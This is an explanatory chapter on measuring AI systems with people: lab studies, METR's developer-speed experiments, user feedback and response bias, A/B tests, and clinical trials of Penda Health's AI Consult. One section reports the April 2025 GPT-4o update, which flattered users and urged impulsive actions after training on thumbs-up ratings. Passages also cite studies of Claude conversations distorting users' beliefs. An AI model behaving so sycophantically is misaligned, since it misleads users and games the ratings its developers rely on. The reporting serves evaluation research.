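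Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal happened because the two tasks require different amounts of mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can decide about a meal while barely reading it. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the example photos, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention. If so, thinking aloud can change the behavior that researchers use it to study, though a sample of 11 is only weak evidence of this.

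The team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But the study used a single task, and average trust ratings in the decision task differed by only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Newer work is more favorable to self-reports. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments with models instructed to make false claims. Participants' ratings of an advisor mostly matched how much they relied on it. Where the two differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the advisor's quality. Without feedback on their answers, participants relied on bad advisors as much as on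 better ones but rated them somewhat lower. This happened in conversations but not when the advisor gave only a hint.

These findings limit Buçinca and colleagues' result but don't overturn it. Ratings can partly indicate how far people follow advice, or how good the advisor is, and still be higher for the design that leads to worse decisions.

### Does the person add anything?

Most user studies compare people with and without AI, and AI usually helps. Vaccaro and colleagues asked whether people working with AI do better than the AI alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested the person, the AI and the two together. To combine different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

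People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment, in both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People using the AI did better than the AI alone only on birds, probably because people who know the subject can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who don't may overrule it when it is right. Across the experiments, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference.

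The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than that partner when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results that gain could be chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that these experiments came before today's language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 analysis, weakens that objection. It covers 1,955 results and updates itself as new studies appear. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because few of the studies tested the AI alone, and the rest cannot show whether the person added anything.

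These results do not show that the hospital should remove the doctor. In these experiments the correct answer is known and the relevant facts are mostly on the screen, whereas a doctor may have learned something from the patient that never reached the record. The results also vary greatly between studies. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance by giving the person and the AI the parts each did better, which is too few to settle whether that works better.

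### Felt speed and measured speed

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers on large open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, lasting two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Because the tasks were listed before assignment, programmers using AI could not appear more productive by splitting their work into more tasks.

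Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. (By contrast, Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speed-up for the web-server trial of Copilot.)

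The programmers also recorded the measured times, task by task. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6. But they misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because nobody can see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

Screen recordings helped to explain the delay. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The AI also lacked much of their knowledge of the projects. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code. It also can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

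*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025. It had 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first study. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero change.

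METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Task times were also hard to measure because some people worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

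Withholding tasks can make a study underestimate how much time AI saves. In a hypothetical set of ten equally long tasks, AI halves the time for four and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the study includes only seven tasks and measures a saving of 7%. Random assignment does not correct this, because the tasks are withheld before assignment. METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

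Surveys are a cheaper alternative to controlled studies. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers could be true, since AI makes it quick to build things that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build. But the first study gives good reason to doubt such numbers. METR's own staff, who knew about that study, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

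A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design solves the problem of withheld tasks, but it measures the gain over an older model rather than over no AI, and only on a single task that METR chose.

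### Putting working conditions into the laboratory

A wrong answer in ChatBench cost the participant a ten-cent bonus. When Chang and colleagues tested this bonus, it raised accuracy by about 3 points, but that is weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could kill someone. Participants also had no ringing phone or queue of patients to distract them, and they finished too soon to form habits or lose skills.

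Controlled studies usually leave out colleagues too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined records of software work at 718 firms as they adopted AI. Programmers produced code faster, but the firms' output did not rise by as much. After AI agents arrived, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back. Becker et al. counted the time programmers spent responding to reviews but not the reviewers' own time, so even their unusually realistic study would have missed much of this extra reviewing work.

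Researchers can restore some of these conditions. They could have the phone ring in the middle of an order, give each doctor a pharmacist who has to approve the changes, and bring the same doctors back every week for three months. This costs more and requires them to know which conditions matter. For example, researchers will probably give every participant a completed allergy list unless they have heard that busy doctors type "none" into the allergy field. If they know about this habit, they can use the same order form, add time pressure, and measure how often it happens.

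## Ratings, comments and usage logs from live users

A developer can learn about problems like the false "none" entries from live users through several channels, each with its own gaps.

### What each channel records

| Channel | What it records | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user approved of one reply | Few people click, and a click carries no reason |
| Comments inside the tool | What the user thought was wrong or right | Writing takes time, and someone has to read the result |
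| Complaints and incident reports | Problems that bothered someone enough to write | Harm that nobody noticed, or nobody linked to the AI, never arrives |
| Edits and overrides | How far people changed or rejected the output | A change may correct an error or just suit someone's taste |
| Abandonment | Who stopped using the system, and when | It comes late, gives no cause, and is impossible where use is compulsory |
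| Interviews and observation at work | What people were trying to do and how they got round obstacles | Samples are small, and people may behave differently when someone is watching |

Clicks, edits and visits can be counted, which shows how often something happens. Comments, interviews and observation can show why.

Usage rates depend on what the developer counts as use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 100 physicians who could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of 919 replies, but kept a large part of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. Physicians took 153 seconds when they kept a large part of the draft and 157 when they started from a blank page, so the drafts saved no measurable time. The logs do not show whether physicians rewrote drafts to correct errors or to sound more like themselves.

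Heavy use is also weak evidence of quality. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* describes software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Its use grew from 675 sessions in November 2024 to about 25,000 a month by August 2026. Yet the roughly 70 physicians who answered a survey rated documentation quality lower than any other topic. They also typically reported saving 16 to 30 minutes per shift, which may be why they tolerated the notes.

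Logs can sometimes show what users did after receiving a system's advice. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that lets language models read a patient's whole record. One of its automated tools flags patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on the flags was 81% positive, but of the patients they confirmed as suitable, they referred only 20% to inpatient hospice care. Finding out what happened to the rest would mean asking the staff. The Stanford team also heard from users through 15 interviews, two surveys and a staff chat channel. Partly in response, it added records from other hospitals and let clinicians choose which period to search.

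Users also give feedback while asking for something else. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google programmers and a coding assistant. The programmers rated only 0.6% of turns, but a language model detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of all turns, usually frustration with the previous answer. Its labels matched human judgement in 75% of a hand-checked sample, which is accurate enough to find conversations worth reading but not to measure quality precisely. Frustrated programmers were slightly less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15. Programmers can also be happy with code that contains a subtle bug, so positive feeling doesn't show that the code is correct.

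User feedback can improve answers in ways that AI judges miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect (2026)* reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they received the user's feedback, but AI judges often preferred the answers written without it. A developer who relied on such a judge to save money could wrongly conclude that the users' comments were useless.

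### A hospital assistant from pilot to routine use

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels. It works inside the record system and answers questions about the patient. Clinicians can rate each reply, pick a reason and add a comment.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with an AI assistant. Eighteen used it daily, and five gave up after trying it. They rated 47 of 815 replies (5.8%), with 25 thumbs up and 22 down. The resulting 53% approval rate is almost useless as a score because its margin of error is about 14 points either way.

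The 18 comments are more useful. One physician wrote that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology. The team found that the hospital's system had not indexed pathology results correctly, a fault that a benchmark built from complete records would not have revealed. Other physicians complained that the assistant had answered in Spanish or had given no answer after three minutes.

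The comments also show that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can carry little information by itself. One physician gave a reply a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. The surgeon's letter described procedures on two different muscles, and the assistant had assigned both to one. Another physician gave a thumbs-down and wrote that the system was "amazing" but could not see the patient's cancer history. A third reported a hallucination because the assistant had mentioned that doctors were considering palliative care, which was not in the notes, but the physician added that this was true.

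The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations but rated fewer than 1% of replies. They left 190 ratings, whereas at the pilot's rate they would have left almost 1,200. Of the 190 ratings, 90 were positive and 100 negative, so approval fell from 53% in the pilot to 47%. This drop does not show that the assistant got worse, because a difference of this size could easily be chance and the raters were no longer a small group of senior volunteers.

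Griot and colleagues suspect that the volunteers rated more because they were keen and knew they were being studied. On a busy ward, staff have to take time from patient care to rate an answer, and they have little reason to rate one that is merely good enough. The researchers doubt that ratings alone can keep such a system safe, and suggest reviewing a sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe replies. Their study did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

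### Who responds

Suppose 10,000 people use the prescription assistant and 10% of them are dissatisfied. If 4% of the dissatisfied users respond, against 1% of the satisfied ones, the developer receives 40 negative responses and 90 positive ones. About 31% of the feedback is negative, three times the true share. In general,

negative share = d·r_d / (d·r_d + (1 − d)·r_s),

where d is the share of users who are dissatisfied, and r_d and r_s are the response rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users.

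Suppose the assistant stays the same, but satisfied users get used to it and only 0.5% of them still respond. The developer receives 40 negative and 45 positive responses, and the negative share rises from 31% to 47%. If instead 15% of users are dissatisfied, but most have given up complaining and only 2% of them respond, the developer receives 30 negative and 85 positive responses. The negative share falls to 26%, which looks like an improvement even though 50% more users are dissatisfied.

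Correcting for this response bias requires knowing how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones. When 31% of responses are negative, 18% of users are dissatisfied if dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond, but only 4% are if they are ten times as likely.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a statistical correction on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality of each answer. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's method, which groups conversations by topic, was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough figures for how often a thumbs-up arrives and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Similar methods without this information were off by 22 to 33 points.

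The claim that any operator can get both figures from the feedback channel seems too optimistic. In the first example above, there are 4 thumbs-down for every 9 thumbs-up, but that ratio depends on who responds as well as on quality, and the response rates differ by 4 to 1. A safer method is to contact a random sample of users and follow up with those who don't answer.

*Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* shows the same difficulty in real data from two surveys of one hospital pilot. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors, fell from +20 to about +12. The number of detractors stayed at five, while the number of enthusiasts fell from nine to seven and the response rate from 71% to 49%. But the median willingness to recommend the tool rose from 7.5 to 8 out of 10, so a manager could have reported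 either a decline or an improvement from the same 37 questionnaires.

The problem also affects much larger datasets. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to do so seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers warn that the mix of users who send ratings may have changed over that period.

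Volunteered feedback can also make a system look better than it is. At Stanford, about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of sessions and checked the 719 summaries in them against the patients' records. On average, a summary contained 2.33 claims that the record contradicted or did not support, although half the summaries had at most one. The audit does not show how serious the errors were, but it includes errors that users did not notice and so could not report.

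### Why feedback tools yield so little

Users leave no feedback partly because of the tools they are given. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. They then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess the feedback tools of eBay and other companies.

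Feedback buttons were often hard to find. Some products put them in a menu or showed them only when the user hovered over the answer. Labels could be as vague as "Report", and companies rarely explained what they would do with the feedback or how the user would benefit. Some feedback forms let users choose only one problem, or offered puzzling categories such as "Being lazy". Others did not list bias or offensive content, so users might not realise that the company wanted to hear about them.

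The team designed a prototype with thumb buttons next to the AI's output. Clicking one opened an optional form with eight common problems and a text box. Users then saw a thank-you message and had a few seconds to withdraw their feedback. Thirteen eBay buyers and sellers imagined a problem with an AI feature and tried to report it.

Most participants liked the ready-made options, but most also didn't realise they could choose several. Some thought the box for "any other feedback" was only for problems missing from the list. Some ignored the thumbs buttons when they met a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, because they saw the buttons as a simple vote. They searched the menus for a way to report the problem instead. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a separate "Report a problem" route, an instruction to choose all options that apply, and a text box that clearly accepts any comment.

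This test measured whether people could use the form when they were each paid $50 to report an imaginary problem and had no other work waiting. It did not measure whether the prototype brings in more feedback during real use, or whether product teams fix more faults as a result. eBay funded the research, employs two of the four authors and edited the paper to protect confidential information, though the outside researchers ran the user tests.

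A better feedback form would not remove the response bias. Redesigning the form might encourage satisfied users to respond more than dissatisfied ones, or the reverse, so a change in approval after the redesign could reflect a change in who responded as well as changes to the AI.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a developer randomly gives some live users the current version and others a new one, then compares the two groups' ratings or behaviour. Both groups should contain a similar mix of users who tend to complain and users who tend to praise, which cancels out much of the response bias. The bias doesn't cancel if the new version changes who responds, for instance because a warmer tone prompts more of the satisfied users to leave a rating.

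Few people leave ratings, so comparing two versions of a system requires large groups of users. Suppose 100,000 people try each version, 1% of them leave one rating each, and approval is 70% for the old version and 73% for the new. Each figure comes from only 1,000 ratings, so the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, and the new version may be no better.

Larger groups do not help if the developer measures the wrong thing. People usually rate a reply as soon as they have read it, before they can find out whether the advice was good. If the AI calls someone's business plan brilliant, they may click thumbs-up and lose their savings on the plan a year later, but a two-week A/B test would record only the thumbs-up.

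### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI described such a failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

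The offline tests generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

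The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which encouraged the model to produce replies that users liked. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests also use these ratings as one measure, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault that the same kind of rating had helped to cause.

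For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article differs from OpenAI's account in some details. OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, so a measure of behaviour had misled the company, as the ratings had.

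An earlier warning came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A program that sorted messages into praise and complaints would have classified these as praise, so someone had to read them to see that something was wrong.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early-testing phase for users. It also said it would put much more weight on long-term satisfaction, but did not explain in its posts how it would measure this.

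Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version was also sycophantic, so restoring it did not fully solve the problem. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so a model can become slightly more flattering with each update and still pass every test.

Later research supports the worry about approval, with some qualifications. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of an assistant that differed only in their instructions. The participants either discussed a political question or got feedback on an email. In a separate benchmark, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Yet the participants found the most accurate version less respectful and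 less satisfying than the others.

Participants did not rate the more flattering version higher than the ordinary one, so approval does not simply rise with sycophancy. Their tasks also gave them little chance to benefit from accuracy, because the political questions had no correct answer and the emails were about equally good with every version.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Asking for ratings later would solve only part of this problem. Some users soon regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them, and a later rating might have reflected that. But most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude encouraged still held those beliefs, and would probably have given it another thumbs-up.

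## Randomised trials in live work, and who judges the result

A field trial randomly assigns access to an AI system, as an A/B test does, but measures whether the work or its results improved. Investigators must choose what to randomise and who judges the result, and either choice can change the answer.

### Randomising cases or workers

A hospital could test the prescription assistant by switching it on for a random half of orders. However, as in a within-subject user study, doctors would apply what they learned from the assistant to the orders without it, which would make its effect look smaller.

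Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) accepted this risk in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, an experiment with 11 teaching assistants who marked homework in a university machine learning course. Written comments on students' answers were optional and had been rare in earlier years. For a random half of the 2,828 answers, a browser extension showed an AI-drafted comment after the teaching assistant had graded the answer. The teaching assistant could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. One person graded all the answers to a given question, so the comparison was always between answers marked by the same person.

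The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points. The assistants spent about 10 seconds more per answer with drafts, at least partly because they commented more often. They used the drafts less as the semester went on, in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last, but answers with drafts continued to get more comments than answers without.

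Students rated the comments from the two halves almost identically, at 3.48 and 3.47 out of 5. Course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which half each came from. They preferred the comment written with a draft available in 62% of pairs and the other comment in 4%. The two results are compatible, because small differences are easier to notice side by side and most of the experts' preferences were mild. Neither result shows whether the students learned more.

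Several assistants said they had saved useful drafts and adapted them for other answers with the same mistake, possibly including answers in the control half. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore think the true effect may be larger than the one they measured. The measured effect could also be too large, if assistants who were short of time concentrated their effort on the answers that came with a draft. Randomising the assistants instead would have been worse, because with six people in one group and five in the other, a single keen commenter could have decided the result.

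Clinicians can easily carry medical advice over from one patient to the next, so trials in clinics often randomise them rather than patients. Each clinician's patients then form a cluster, all in the same arm of the trial.

### The design effect

Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another. They may live in the same neighbourhood, and they all experience the same clinician's habits, so the hundredth patient adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between clinicians, as opposed to between patients of the same clinician. If each clinician treats m patients, a trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients than one that randomises patients individually, by a factor called the design effect:

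design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Without clustering, the number of patients needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

For a tool that cuts treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per arm. If each clinician treats 94 patients and ρ is 0.01 (an illustrative value), the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93. The trial then needs about 20,800 patients per arm, or almost 42,000 patients and 440 clinicians in total. A tool that halved failures to 1.0% would need only about 2,300 patients per arm before adjusting for clustering.

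Each additional patient treated by the same clinician adds less information than the last. With ρ at 0.01, a clinician's 94 patients provide as much information as 49 independent ones, and 1,000 provide as much as 91. The equivalent never exceeds 100, however many patients the clinician treats, so a larger trial has to recruit more clinicians.

### AI Consult: errors in the written record

AI Consult is an error checker that Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its electronic record system. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. As they fill in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it and returns a green tick, a yellow advisory that they may open, or a red alert that they must acknowledge. Penda set the timing and thresholds of the alerts by testing them repeatedly with clinicians.

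*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then scored a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

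During those weeks Penda also coached clinicians with the tool and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. In the preceding month, without coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance, so the 13% reduction probably reflects both the tool and the coaching.

The panel's standard was strict. The published figures imply that it found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% with it. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Most people with a cough or an upset stomach recover even if a physician would find fault with the prescription. A process measure, such as the panel's error rate, can therefore improve a great deal while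 an outcome measure hardly changes.

The reviewers often disagreed. Two physicians independently scored about a quarter of the records, and their agreement on whether an error was present was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, because the reviewers did not know who had the tool.

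A bias shared by all the reviewers is more worrying. They could judge only what the clinician had written, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. If a clinician asked about allergies but did not record the answer, a reviewer would probably have concluded that nobody asked. Better record-keeping may therefore explain some of the fall in history-taking errors.

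Korom and colleagues also gave the physicians' review task to two AI models, whose reviews showed reductions in treatment errors of 22% and 19%, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews. They acknowledge that clinicians may have adapted their notes to suit a language model, since one was checking them all day.

AI Consult also ran for the control clinicians, but with its alerts hidden. Both groups could therefore be compared on the share of visits in which the first check of any part produced a red alert. During the study, this share fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. Clinicians who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to write notes that did not trigger red alerts. If each clinician had alternated between working with and without the tool, this learning would have carried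 over into the control visits.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are among the authors. Korom and colleagues say larger studies are needed to measure the effect on patients.

### The trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed between April and July 2025. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and pairs of physicians from an independent panel judged each reported event. None of them knew whether the clinician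 had used AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio (the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it) was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A value below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant.

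The notes did improve. Across the 2,000 records the panel read, the odds of it agreeing that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult. The odds were 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. Clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have been grading some of GPT-4o's writing.

Measures of specific decisions did not show the same improvement. Among patients with a fever, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. The trial also found no clear difference in how often they diagnosed or treated high blood pressure, or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small (only 315 patients had a fever), so the trial could have missed moderate improvements.

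### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio favours it. This can happen when one group has more of its patients at clinics where failures are common. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
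| Clinic B | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 in 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both | 100 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 in 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic with the higher failure rate. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The two groups in the Kenyan trial were spread just as unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. The trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than the 9,691 patients, and chance can easily leave so few people unevenly distributed across 16 clinics. Differences between individual clinicians can distort the raw totals in the same way.

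The adjustment is reasonable, and Agweyu and colleagues allowed for clinic and clinician in all their main analyses. Even so, a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weaker evidence than one also visible in the raw rates. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics.

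### Red alerts: good advice, partly followed

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red alert. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% and mostly so in 42.4%. It rated the advice as neutral in 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 3.1%, and plainly unsafe and inappropriate in 1.1%. For an earlier version of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 visits. That review was not limited to red alerts, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

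Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice of how far to follow it justified in 28.4% of cases. Even if the panel disapproved of every case of full adherence, it must have disapproved of at least about 65% of the cases in which clinicians followed the advice partly or not at all.

If the panel was right, much of the tool's potential benefit was lost because clinicians did not act on its warnings. But the review was retrospective, and a clinician may have had a good reason that was missing from the record, such as the patient being unable to afford the recommended test. The tool also sometimes issued warnings even when the reason was in the record. One clinician in the earlier study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could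 not keep medicine down.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and the panel attributed none of them to AI Consult. With no attributed events among about 4,700 patients, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 1 in 1,600, or somewhat higher with clustering. Agweyu and colleagues also caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

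### No benefit, or too small a trial?

The trial's designers planned for the tool to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which with 90 patients per clinician corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006, and aimed to enrol 9,000 patients. The estimated odds ratio of 0.77 would reduce a 2.0% failure rate to roughly 1.5%, about half the planned reduction. With the same design effect, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a reduction that small.

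The confidence interval, which runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, is therefore more informative than the word "null". A halving of failures looks unlikely, but a moderate benefit and no benefit are both still possible. The central estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or one for every 200. At 4 cents per patient, GPT-4o would cost about $8 for each failure avoided, so even a modest effect would be worth having if it were real.

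Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are harder to study. In the trial, 14 patients were admitted or died with the tool, and 17 without it. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients per arm, even without clustering. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

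There are also reasons to expect a small effect on this outcome. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Penda had regular audits and peer review before AI Consult, which left less to improve. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some control clinicians may already have learned from the tool, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

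The trial's fourteen-day follow-up is too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and a follow-up call could have recorded the treatment as successful. This is only one case, so it does not show how often the tool prevents hidden harm.

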